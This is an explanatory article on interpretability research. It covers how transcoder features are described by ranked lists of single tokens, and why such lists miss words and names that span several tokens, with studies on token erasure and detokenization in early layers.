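# Multi-token words and the limits of describing sparse features by lists of single tokens

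## How fixed weights give a sparse feature two lists of tokens

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal computations. In language models, they often study sparse features. A sparse feature is a component of an auxiliary network that is active on few inputs and frequently corresponds to something a person can name, such as surnames or semicolons. A researcher can describe a sparse feature from fixed weights alone, without running the model on any text, by making two ranked lists of tokens, the pieces of text that a model takes in and puts out. One list ranks tokens by how strongly they activate the feature, and the other by how much the feature raises their chance of coming next.

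Both lists take their entries from the model's vocabulary, which contains only single tokens. Language models learn to treat many words, names and phrases that span several tokens as single items, but neither list has an entry for such an item. How much a description loses as a result depends on how the lists are made and on what the model does with the separate tokens.

### From text to output scores

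A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Each token is a whole word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. Before training the model, developers usually build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common strings become single tokens, while rarer ones stay split into several.

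The cuts often don't follow meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", neither of which corresponds to "patrol" or "-ing". A fragment is a token that is only part of a longer word or phrase, as "rolling" is here. Small changes of spelling also move the cuts. In the same model, "Hawaii" takes two tokens and "hawaii" takes four. According to *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini may cut "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". Larger vocabularies leave more words whole, but no finite vocabulary can include every name. Llama-2-7b has about 32,000 tokens, and its successor Llama-3-8b has about 128,000.

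The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector learned in training and fixed afterwards. In GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, an embedding has 768 numbers. The embedding matrix $\mathbf{W_E}$ contains one embedding for each token in the vocabulary. At each position in the text, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

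A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer of neurons) then works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ and position $t$ as

$$\mathbf{x}_{mid}^{(l,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = \mathbf{x}_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(\mathbf{x}_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

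where the sum runs over the attention heads $h$ of the layer. Each part adds its output to what was there before. The residual stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, and this is the property that makes both lists possible.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W_U}$, which has one row per token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes this process step by step.

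### From neurons to sparse features

Early work on interpreting MLPs studied their neurons, the obvious components to start with. Many neurons, however, fire on several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are wide auxiliary networks that learn to reconstruct a model's internal vectors while keeping only a few of their own units active at a time. These units, called features, are often easier to name than neurons.

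Sparse autoencoders make it hard to tell how one feature gives rise to another, because thousands of neurons lie between a feature below an MLP and a feature above it, and each neuron's response depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of finding that, on one input, a feature for Polish last names causes a later feature to fire. This result does not show whether English last names would do the same, or whether there are inputs on which the Polish-name feature fires and the later one does not.

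As a remedy they took up the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored: a wide and sparsely active network that researchers train to imitate one MLP layer. It takes the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and approximates the MLP's output:

$$\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W_{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b_{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W_{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b_{dec}}$$

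The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each entry $z_i$ of $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $\mathbf{W_{enc}}$ is that feature's encoder vector, $\mathbf{f}_{enc}$, the direction that it reads from the residual stream. Column $i$ of $\mathbf{W_{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, $\mathbf{f}_{dec}$, the direction that it writes back. Training minimises

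$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

so the transcoder pays for every departure from the real MLP and, at a rate that $\lambda_1$ sets, for every bit of activation. Dunefsky and colleagues made their transcoders 32 times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 24,576 features per layer in GPT-2 small.

Transcoder features seem about as readable as those of sparse autoencoders. The same researchers looked at 50 random features of each kind from a layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which network a feature came from, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's to be interpretable. The sample was small, though, and the judges were themselves making the case for transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* has since extended the design, replacing a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write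 to several later layers.

### The fixed weight between two features

Take a feature $i'$ in the transcoder of layer $l'$. While it is active, its activation at position $t$ equals $\mathbf{f}_{enc}^{(l',i')} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{mid}^{(l',t)}$ plus a constant. The residual stream is a sum, so this dot product breaks up into one term for each thing that earlier parts of the model have added. One of those terms comes from the MLP of an earlier layer $l$. Put the transcoder in that MLP's place, and the output becomes a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The contribution of a single earlier feature $i$ is then

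$$z_i^{(l)} \left(\mathbf{f}_{dec}^{(l,i)} \cdot \mathbf{f}_{enc}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

The activation $z_i^{(l)}$ changes with every input, but the bracketed term is a product of two vectors that are fixed after training. It gives the strength of the connection between the two features on all inputs, and Dunefsky and colleagues call it input-invariant.

The derivation assumes that the transcoder is a good copy of the MLP. It also treats the model's rescaling of the residual stream before each sublayer as multiplication by a constant. The weight covers only the direct route at one position. For a route through an attention head, the bracket becomes $\mathbf{f}_{dec} \cdot (\mathbf{W_{OV}}^T \mathbf{f}_{enc})$, where $\mathbf{W_{OV}}$ is the fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. Where the head copies from depends on the input, and the method takes it as given.

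### The two lists as end cases

A token's embedding enters the residual stream in the same way as a decoder vector does, by addition. It can therefore take the place of the earlier feature in the formula. The product of an embedding with $\mathbf{f}_{enc}$ gives the direct push that this token exerts on the feature, and

$$\mathbf{W_E}^T \mathbf{f}_{enc}$$

gives the push of every token in the vocabulary at once. Dunefsky and colleagues call this vector a de-embedding. Sorted from high to low, it is the feature's de-embedding list.

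At the other end of the model, the rows of $\mathbf{W_U}$ stand where the encoder vector of a later feature stood. The vector

$$\mathbf{W_U}\,\mathbf{f}_{dec}$$

contains, for every token, how much one unit of the feature's activation directly adds to that token's output score. Its ranking is the logit list. The two lists together are the feature's single-token profile.

We can illustrate the arithmetic with an invented model that has a three-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of four tokens. One feature has the encoder vector $(1, 1, -1)$, the decoder vector $(1, -1, 0)$ and a bias of $-1$.

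| Token | Embedding | Product with encoder vector | Unembedding row | Product with decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 2, 0) | −1 |
| Tuesday | (2, −1, 0) | 1 | (2, −1, 1) | 3 |
| green | (0, 0, 2) | −2 | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| the | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The de-embedding list, in order, is "Monday", "Tuesday", "the", "green". The logit list is "Tuesday", "the", "green", "Monday". If the residual stream contains only the embedding of "Monday", the feature's activation is $3 - 1 = 2$, so the feature adds $2 \times 3 = 6$ to the score of "Tuesday" and subtracts 2 from the score of "Monday". If the residual stream contains only the embedding of "Tuesday", the sum is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the feature stays off, even though "Tuesday" is second in the de-embedding list. A token's rank in that list shows how strongly it pushes the feature to activate compared with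 other tokens, but whether the feature activates also depends on the bias and on whatever else is in the residual stream.

### What researchers want the lists for

The usual way to describe a feature is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and have a person or a second language model say what they have in common. The result depends on the choice of text and, if a model writes the description, on that model and its instructions. A single-token profile needs no corpus and no person or model to write a description. It describes the feature's vectors, which are the same for every input. This makes it attractive for safety research, where the most concerning inputs may be ones nobody thought to collect.

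*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, an automatic method that computes both lists and keeps only the tokens whose scores are far from the rest (in GPT-2, four standard deviations from the mean), since many of the smaller products are noise. It adds tokens from the descriptions of strongly connected earlier features, then runs the model on the candidate input tokens and discards those that don't activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context, the descriptions matched or beat those from methods that rely on activations. For features that depend on context, the paper warns that weights alone can be misleading.

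Dunefsky and colleagues used de-embedding lists for a harder task in what they call blind case studies. They picked a feature at random and tried to work out its meaning without looking at any text on which it fired. For one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they used activations on prompts whose text was hidden from them to find which earlier features contributed and from which positions. The de-embedding lists of those earlier features pointed to semicolons at the current position and, before it, an opening bracket, a surname and years such as 1973 and 1967. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside academic citations. When they uncovered the text, the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They had needed the activations to know which lists to consult, but each list proved a reliable label for its own feature.

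### Features for "greater than"

Both sides of the profile worked together in a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already analyzed in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. On average, the model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on end years after the start year than on the rest. MLP layers 8 to 11 did most of the computation, using the start year that attention heads brought from earlier in the sentence.

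No single neuron in MLP 10 could compute the comparison. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of output scores, which its activation only makes stronger or weaker, but the right pattern has a different cut-off for every start year. When Hanna and colleagues added up the outputs of the ten most important neurons, the result was a rough version of "greater than".

A transcoder feature has the same restriction because its decoder vector is fixed, but Dunefsky and colleagues found that features divide the job in a way that is easier to interpret. They ran 100 prompts of this form, one for each start year from 1700 to 1799, and took the three layer 10 features whose activation varied most. For each feature, they plotted two scores across the two-digit tokens. One measures how strongly a start year activates the feature, and the other measures how much the feature promotes or suppresses that number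 as an answer. The start years that activated a feature most came after the years it suppressed and before the years it promoted, so each feature covers a range of start years and pushes the answer past that range. With fewer than 24 units left in the layer, features also preserved the model's performance better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature ended this advantage because it promoted all the year tokens about equally.

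The researchers computed the input scores in these plots through an attention head, rather than directly as $\mathbf{W_E}^T \mathbf{f}_{enc}$, because the start year sits several positions before the place where the model has to answer. For each layer-10 feature, they found the ten first-layer features with the strongest fixed connection to it through head 1 of layer 9. They then computed the ordinary de-embedding scores of those ten, added them up in proportion to the connection, and rescaled the sum to fit the graph. This method uses only fixed weights, but it requires knowing which head to use. Two-digit numbers came out near the top even though they make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens, which is good evidence that the connection is real.

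The task also suits GPT-2's vocabulary unusually well. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the second token contains exactly the digits the comparison needs. Hanna and colleagues deliberately left out years that GPT-2 keeps as one token, such as 1700, because ordinary text is never tokenized as "17" followed by "00".

### A feature for Polish surnames

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced de-embeddings using the example of a feature from the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Its highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. The list suggests Eastern European names more broadly, since "-chenko" is typically Ukrainian and "-oglu" Turkish.

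All five entries, however, are only the endings of names. The reader fills in the rest from memory, and a feature that responds to these fragments anywhere, inside a surname or not, would have the same list. First-layer features may do roughly that, since Dunefsky and colleagues observe that they tend to respond to single tokens. Another first-layer feature in their study had "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston" at the top of its list. This list shows complete surnames instead of fragments only because these English names are common enough in the text used to build GPT-2's tokenizer to have their own tokens.

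*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the early and middle layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word at its last token. A feature in a later layer can respond to one particular surname, but a list of single tokens could at best show how that surname ends.

### When a single-token profile would be complete

A de-embedding list would be complete if a feature's activation depended only on the current token, but activation often depends on more than that, even when no words are split. In another of the blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues examined a layer-8 feature whose connections led back to first-layer features with "caught", "captured" and "catch" in their lists. They expected it to fire on past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it fired only on "caught" and on none of the synonyms. The grammar of the sentence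 also mattered, with an activation of 19.97 for "He was caught" and 0.81 for "He caught the ball". The current token is the same in both sentences, so no score for that token can explain the difference.

The logit list also assumes that a feature affects the next-token scores only directly. This is guaranteed only in the last layer. Later layers can read the output of a feature in any earlier layer, and attention heads can carry it to later positions. Hanna and colleagues tested the direct and indirect paths by replacing the output of MLP 8 with its output for a different start year. Performance fell by 14 percent when they did this on the direct path to the scores, and by 39 percent when they did it on the paths through later MLPs. When they multiplied MLP 8's output by the unembedding matrix, as the logit list does with a decoder vector, the "greater than" pattern did not appear. They measured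 a whole layer's activations on given inputs, and the logit list might describe a single feature's effect better or worse than this, but every feature below the last layer can affect the scores through the same indirect paths.

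## When several tokens form one unit

A list of single tokens has no entry for "Neil Young" or "northeastern". How much that matters depends on which strings a language model handles as single items. The model's vocabulary contains only the tokens, so researchers have to infer these strings from the model's internal vectors.

A multi-token unit is a word, name or phrase that spans several tokens and that the model treats as one item. A single vector inside the network represents the whole unit, so later layers can use it without going back to the separate tokens. This vector usually appears at the unit's final token, called the last-fragment position, because these models process text from left to right. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle before it reaches "Needle", since "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station". There are exceptions,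 such as the Eiffel Tower, which a model may already be able to identify after "The", "E" and "iff".

Whether several tokens form a unit in this sense depends on the model's activations, the vectors it computes for a given text. Even when they do, a sparse feature's fixed encoder vector may not match that unit.

### Kinds of unit

Examples of multi-token units in the literature range from chopped-up common words to whole phrases, and they pose different problems for a list.

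In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split common words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "table", which they feed to the model as "ta" and "ble". Because the vocabulary still contains "table", a single-token list can name it, and researchers can compare the model's vector for the split word with its vector for the intact one. They cannot make this comparison for "Northeastern" in Llama-2-7b, because the tokenizer splits it into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" and has no single token for the whole word.

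In a compound such as "social security", each token is a complete word. A list can contain "security" but, as with the surname endings, it does not show whether the feature activates only when the rest of the unit is present. Names can consist of whole words, fragments or both, and the split can depend on whether a space comes first. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but becomes "Har" and "vard" without one. The same name can therefore have several token sequences, and a person may also have more than one name.

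Idioms are even less fixed. "Break a leg" hardly varies when it is a wish for good luck, but many idioms change tense or allow extra words in the middle. Other concepts have no fixed wording, so no token sequence of any length would describe them. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active throughout French text, and another that is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go.

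| Kind | Example | Pieces | Fixed token sequence? | Whole item in the vocabulary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, split on purpose | table | fragments | yes | yes |
| Word the tokenizer always splits | northeastern | fragments | yes, for each spelling | no |
| Compound | social security | whole words | yes | no |
| Name | Neil Young | whole words or fragments | yes, for each form of the name | no, if the tokenizer splits it |
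| Idiom | break a leg | whole words | roughly | no |
| Concept spread over a passage | text in French | any | no | no |

### Meaning that the parts do not predict

Feucht and colleagues identify low compositionality as the property that words, names and idioms share. This means that the meaning of the whole cannot be predicted from the meanings of its parts. A reader cannot work out the theatrical wish "break a leg" from "break" and "leg", or "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling". A model that handles such items correctly must therefore have stored something about the combination.

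Whether a word's meaning can be worked out from its tokens depends on where the tokenizer splits it. An English speaker can work out "northeastern" from "north", "east" and a familiar ending, but not from "ort" and "astern". A dictionary of idioms and opaque compounds would therefore leave out many items that a model has to store, and the right list would change with the tokenizer.

Whether a phrase has low compositionality also depends on how it is used, so the tokens alone don't settle it. In "skiers sometimes break a leg", the tokens are the same as in the idiom, but the meaning follows from the words. If a model has a feature for only the good-luck wish, the entry "break a leg" would describe that feature too broadly. Feucht and colleagues use the phrase as an illustration, but they ran their tests on words and named entities, so their results don't show how a model separates the two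 uses.

Another difficulty is that one unit can sit inside another, as "New York" does in "New York Times". The city's name meets the criterion, and the newspaper's does to a lesser degree. The text up to "York" doesn't determine whether "Times" will follow, so it makes sense for the model to represent the city there and the newspaper one position later. The two units can coexist because they end at different tokens. But a method that divides text into non-overlapping segments can include only one of them. The method that Feucht and colleagues built had this problem with a swimmer's biography that mentions the Australian Institute of Sport, where the highest-scoring segment in the article was "Australian Institute".

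### Neurons that respond to several tokens

The first direct evidence came from individual neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained language models with a modified activation function meant to make single neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers they found neurons that fire on the last token of a particular word. One fires on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts that others respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer splits into "Libert" and "arian". Elhage and colleagues called this "de-tokenization". Researchers now use the term for the whole early-layer computation that combines fragments into a representation of a word or phrase.

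These were selected examples from unusual models. The same team had made almost no progress on early neurons in ordinary models, and it described this part of its work as neither rigorous nor systematic. It had also judged neurons by the passages that activated them most strongly, and later warned that a neuron can respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to many others when it is weakly active.

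Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem in Pythia, a family of ordinary models from the research group EleutherAI. They chose 21 compounds whose words mean something quite different on their own, among them "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they trained sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons, to distinguish it from pairs that share just one of its words. For "social security", such pairs would include "social media" and "national security". Many single neurons were enough to make this distinction almost perfectly.

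On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated strings. One neuron in the second layer of the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven". Of its 20 strongest activations over 10 billion tokens, 16 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A reader of those 20 passages could not have told that the neuron also responds to "prime factors".

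The compound is still clearly represented, but across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security" and are mostly inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each neuron also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition. It suits multi-token units because only one two-token sequence can end at each position, and units that never occur together rarely interfere. Sparse features are meant to undo this sharing, so a transcoder might have one feature for "social security" where the model has three overlapping neurons.

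Most of this evidence comes from activations, but some comes from the model's weights. In an idealised model of superposition, neurons that detect token sequences have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron off until several matching inputs arrive together. Gurnee and colleagues measured both quantities for every neuron in seven Pythia models and found this combination concentrated in the early layers. This supports their account of what those layers do in general, but it doesn't show which unit any one neuron responds to.

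### Token erasure

Neurons show that models detect particular combinations of tokens, but finding these one compound at a time does not reveal how many units a model has. Feucht and colleagues tried to list the units directly, using an unexpected effect.

Earlier work had found that models keep facts about a subject mostly at its last token. The team wondered whether the vector there also encodes the tokens before it, so that "Wars" in "Star Wars" would contain some trace of "Star". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the residual stream at one position and predict a token at or near that position. Each layer had its own probes, for offsets from three tokens back to one token ahead. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, and tested them on factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only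 the statements that the model could complete correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b.

At most positions, the probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell gradually across the layers. At the last token of a subject, it fell steeply, and by around layer 10 of 32 much of the information about these tokens was hard to recover. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They also found it in Llama-3-8b, and at the last tokens of split words and named entities in Wikipedia articles.

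Two comparisons make the result more convincing. The drop was much weaker for the first and middle tokens of a subject, which makes it less likely that the drop came from the probes seeing too few names in training. Single-token subjects showed no such loss, and the probes could still identify the preceding token nearly 100 percent of the time. The effect is therefore associated with having several tokens, and being the subject of a factual statement is not enough to produce it.

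#### From erasure to a vocabulary

The next step was to score any span of text by how closely it fits this pattern. For a span of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{D_{\text{last}} + D_{\text{inside}} - D_{\text{before}}}{2n+1}$$

All three quantities are based on the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token. $D_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the span's final token, measured at that token's own position. The other two use probes that predict the tokens one and two positions back, applied at every position in the span. $D_{\text{inside}}$ is the sum of their drops for tokens inside the span, and $D_{\text{before}}$ is the sum for tokens before its start. A span scores well if the model erases information about the span's own tokens but keeps information about the preceding text.

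For "Star Wars", the formula combines five drops. It adds the loss of "Wars" and the loss of "Star", both measured at "Wars", and subtracts the other three drops because they measure the loss of whatever came before "Star". If the earlier text stays just as readable, complete erasure gives a two-token span a score of $2/5$ and a four-token span $6/9$. The score thus favours longer items, and few two-token sequences appear among the fifty best for Llama-2-7b.

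An algorithm then cut 500 documents into high-scoring, non-overlapping segments, and the researchers kept every multi-token segment that occurred more than once. To check the result, they counted how many of these segments were words that the tokenizer splits or names that a standard language-processing tool recognizes.

| Model | Text | Sequences found | Share that are split words or names |
|---|---|---|---|
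| Llama-2-7b | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 44.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | Pile | 1,658 | 29.68% |
| Llama-3-8b | Wikipedia | 892 | 5% |
| Llama-3-8b | Pile | 819 | 3% |

The list for Llama-2-7b includes "Mediterranean", "intermittently" and "North Dakota". It also includes "liquid cry", presumably from "liquid crystal", and "enn State". The method recovered only under 2 percent of the text's split words and names with Llama-2-7b, and about 0.1 percent or less with Llama-3-8b.

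Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8b scores badly on this check partly because its vocabulary is four times as large. More words are already single tokens, so its units would be longer phrases and pieces of code, which the check does not count. Some of its sequences fit that explanation, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", but others, such as "an unincorpor", are not plausible units. In the swimmer's biography, the top-scoring segment for Llama-3-8b was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and a quotation mark.

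### Whether erasure proves a unit

When a probe fails, it shows only that one kind of classifier can no longer recover the token, which later layers might still have access to in another form. The probes were trained on all positions in ordinary text, so if a model stores token identity differently at the end of a name, their accuracy would fall there even if no information were lost. Feucht and colleagues found that the test sequences were about equally rare in the training text whether or not they were subjects, and that the effect remained after removing the few common sequences. Unfamiliarity is therefore an unlikely cause, but the model may still be storing the tokens in a different format.

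Even if the information really disappears, the cause could be something other than the tokens forming a unit. For example, the stock phrase "thank you for your understanding" scores highly, although its meaning follows from its words and it therefore fails the test of low compositionality. The score cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may store frequent phrases whole, in which case compositionality is the wrong criterion for finding its units, or it may discard the details of text that it can easily predict, without forming a unit.

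The absence of erasure is just as hard to interpret. With coverage this low, either most split words never become units or the method misses nearly all of those that do, and the later evidence makes the second far more likely. Feucht and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and there is no authoritative list of a model's units to check it against. Erasure is a reason to suspect a unit at a given position, but confirming one requires changing the model's activations and observing the effect.

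### Later tests by intervention

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) reports such an experiment on copying. Researchers already knew of induction heads, attention heads that repeat earlier text one token at a time. If "waxwing" has appeared as "w", "ax" and "wing", then at the next "w" such a head finds the earlier "w" and makes "ax" more likely to come next. The experiment tested whether other heads copy the whole word at once.

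To test this, the team gave a model a string of random tokens followed by a name, then the same string again followed by the name's first token. They recorded each head's output at the position just before the repeated name, inserted it into a run in which the first half of the prompt contained different random tokens, and measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that carries only the next token should have no effect on that probability. Some heads had a clear effect. When random tokens replaced the names, the largest effects were at most a third as large.

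These heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, tend to attend to the ends of multi-token words. When the researchers disabled them in Llama-2-7b, the model became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the ordinary induction heads had the reverse effect. The model failed to copy nonsense, and it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word. The researchers also took the output of the concept induction heads while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it into a translation from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

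This is much stronger evidence for units than erasure is, because the vectors that these heads copy causally affect the output and represent a meaning that the model can express in entirely different tokens. Models also retain a separate way of copying literal tokens, so a steep drop at the last-fragment position does not mean that the spelling has vanished from the whole network. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the results of disabling ordinary induction heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

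Busigin and Pinter studied common words that they had split into several tokens themselves. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity, in the second-to-last layer, between the vector at the last token of the split word and the vector for the same word as a single token. A value near 1 means that the model represents the two forms almost identically. In the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth.

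That lowest fifth shows that the right tokens in the right order do not always form a unit. Llama-2-7b recovers "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but fails with "advance" and "d". In the second case, its predicted continuations include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". It also assembles "folder" from two pieces far better than "food", even though both splits begin with "fo". Kaplan and colleagues had reported that detokenization is robust to arbitrary splits such as "ca" and "ts", but these failures limit that finding. A description that uses token sequences may therefore need separate entries for two sequences with the same spelling.

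Canonicity can only be measured for words that also have a single-token version, so Busigin and Pinter had to exclude rare words, technical terms and most proper names, which are the items that single-token lists leave out. Even when canonicity is low, the model may have represented the word in some other way. Kaplan and colleagues tested words outside the vocabulary by taking the vector at the word's last token and feeding it back into the model as if it were an ordinary input embedding. The model could interpret that one vector as the complete word.

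## How early layers assemble a word from its tokens

When a word is split into several tokens, a language model assembles it at the last one, mostly in the early layers. Attention heads bring in information from the earlier tokens, and MLPs combine it with the embedding of the last one. Experiments on several families of models support this outline, but researchers disagree about whether the MLPs retrieve a stored representation of the word or compute one from the pieces. The difference matters for describing features from fixed weights, because researchers could hope to read a list of words off the weights if the MLPs stored each word as a separate entry, but not if they used a general computation.

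### Detokenization as the first stage

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, included detokenization in a wider account of what models do at each depth. They deleted single layers from trained models, or swapped neighbouring layers, and measured how much the predictions changed. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their next-token accuracy, and changes to the middle layers did the least harm, but deleting or swapping the first layer ruined every model's predictions.

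From this and other evidence, the team proposed the stages-of-inference hypothesis, which divides a model's work into four stages. Early layers carry out detokenization. Middle layers build features of the text's meaning, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. Later layers convert these features into candidates for the next token, and the last few layers suppress whatever would only add noise to the prediction.

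Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so deleting it gives later layers a kind of vector they weren't trained on. The resulting damage therefore doesn't show that the first layer joins fragments. Their evidence for joining comes from attention. Heads in the early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia-2.8B has a more specific pattern. They gave the model 16-token sequences in which the last four tokens formed a word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate". At the word's last token, this head attended most strongly to the word's first token. It had no such pattern in sequences that didn't end in a split word.

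Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, describe similar heads, which they call subword merging heads. These carry information from earlier fragments of a word to later ones. The definition excludes heads that simply attend to the previous token. Subword merging heads are among the most important heads in the lower layers when the current token is a later fragment of a word, and unimportant otherwise.

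### When the whole word becomes readable

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes words from nonwords by following the vector at the last token's position through the layers. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 words that the tokenizer splits, keeping tokens that typically begin or end words in those positions. They then classified each item as a word or nonword by the nearest neighbours of its last-token vector. In the first layers, accuracy was little better than chance. The two groups separated between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89 percent in layer 13.

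On the second-to-last token of longer words, the classifier's accuracy reached only 61 percent. These tokens also follow earlier fragments of real words, so the classifier should have done nearly as well on them if the model were only registering familiar sequences. Its higher accuracy on the last token suggests that the model registers the complete word.

To find which word the vector represents, the team used a lens, a method that turns an internal vector into a ranked list of tokens. Their lens compares the vector with every input embedding and picks the closest. It can only identify words that have their own embedding, so the team split single-token words into two to five pieces. From layer 8 on, the lens often identified the whole word, and in layer 15 it did so for more than 80 percent of the words. When a typo caused the split, the lens identified the correctly spelled word about 40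 percent of the time.

For words outside the vocabulary, which have no embedding to compare with, the team fed the last-token vector back in as an input and prompted the model to repeat the word. Success came earlier in this test, rising steeply around layers 3 and 4, and vectors from layers 5 to 7 gave the right word in 64 percent of cases. The team concludes that the whole word can usually be decoded after three to five layers, although some words need as many as 15. For 22.6 percent of the multi-token words, no layer's vector gave the right answer. The model may have no single representation of each of those words, or it may have one that it cannot use when it is fed back as an input.

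The two tests give different depths partly because the lens succeeds only once the vector resembles one particular embedding, whereas in the repetition test the model can process the vector further before it answers.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested the most extreme split by giving three models questions broken into single characters. Using a lens like that of Kaplan and colleagues, they counted how many of the original tokens appeared among the five closest embeddings at any position in the text. The lens recovered about 96 percent of the tokens in Gemma-2-9B's best layer and little more than half in Qwen2.5-7B, yet both models lost fewer than ten percentage points of accuracy. It recovered between 56 and 71 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, which lost more than 30 points. The share of tokens a lens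 recovers is therefore a poor guide to how well different models handle split words.

Interventions gave a clearer result. When Yang and colleagues prevented the characters of a token from attending to one another in the first five layers, recovery of the original tokens fell substantially. They also removed each original token's direction from the residual stream at its characters, which badly harmed the model's answers when the removal began in the early layers but hardly affected them when it began late. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lens found only about a quarter of the tokens early on and most of them much later, but only the early removals did much damage. A lens can therefore show a word most clearly well after the layers where the model uses it.

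### From attention to the MLP

Kaplan and colleagues looked for signs of the two steps separately. For attention, they measured how much the second token attends to the first in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles, and compared this with how much single-token words attend to the token before them. Second tokens attended clearly more to the preceding token than single-token words did in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), and less in layers 3 to 17. The pattern was irregular in later layers. Words of three and four tokens gave similar results.

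This is consistent with the model gathering the earlier fragments quickly and then mostly no longer using them. But attention weights show only where a head reads from. A head can attend strongly to a fragment and still pass on little that later layers use.

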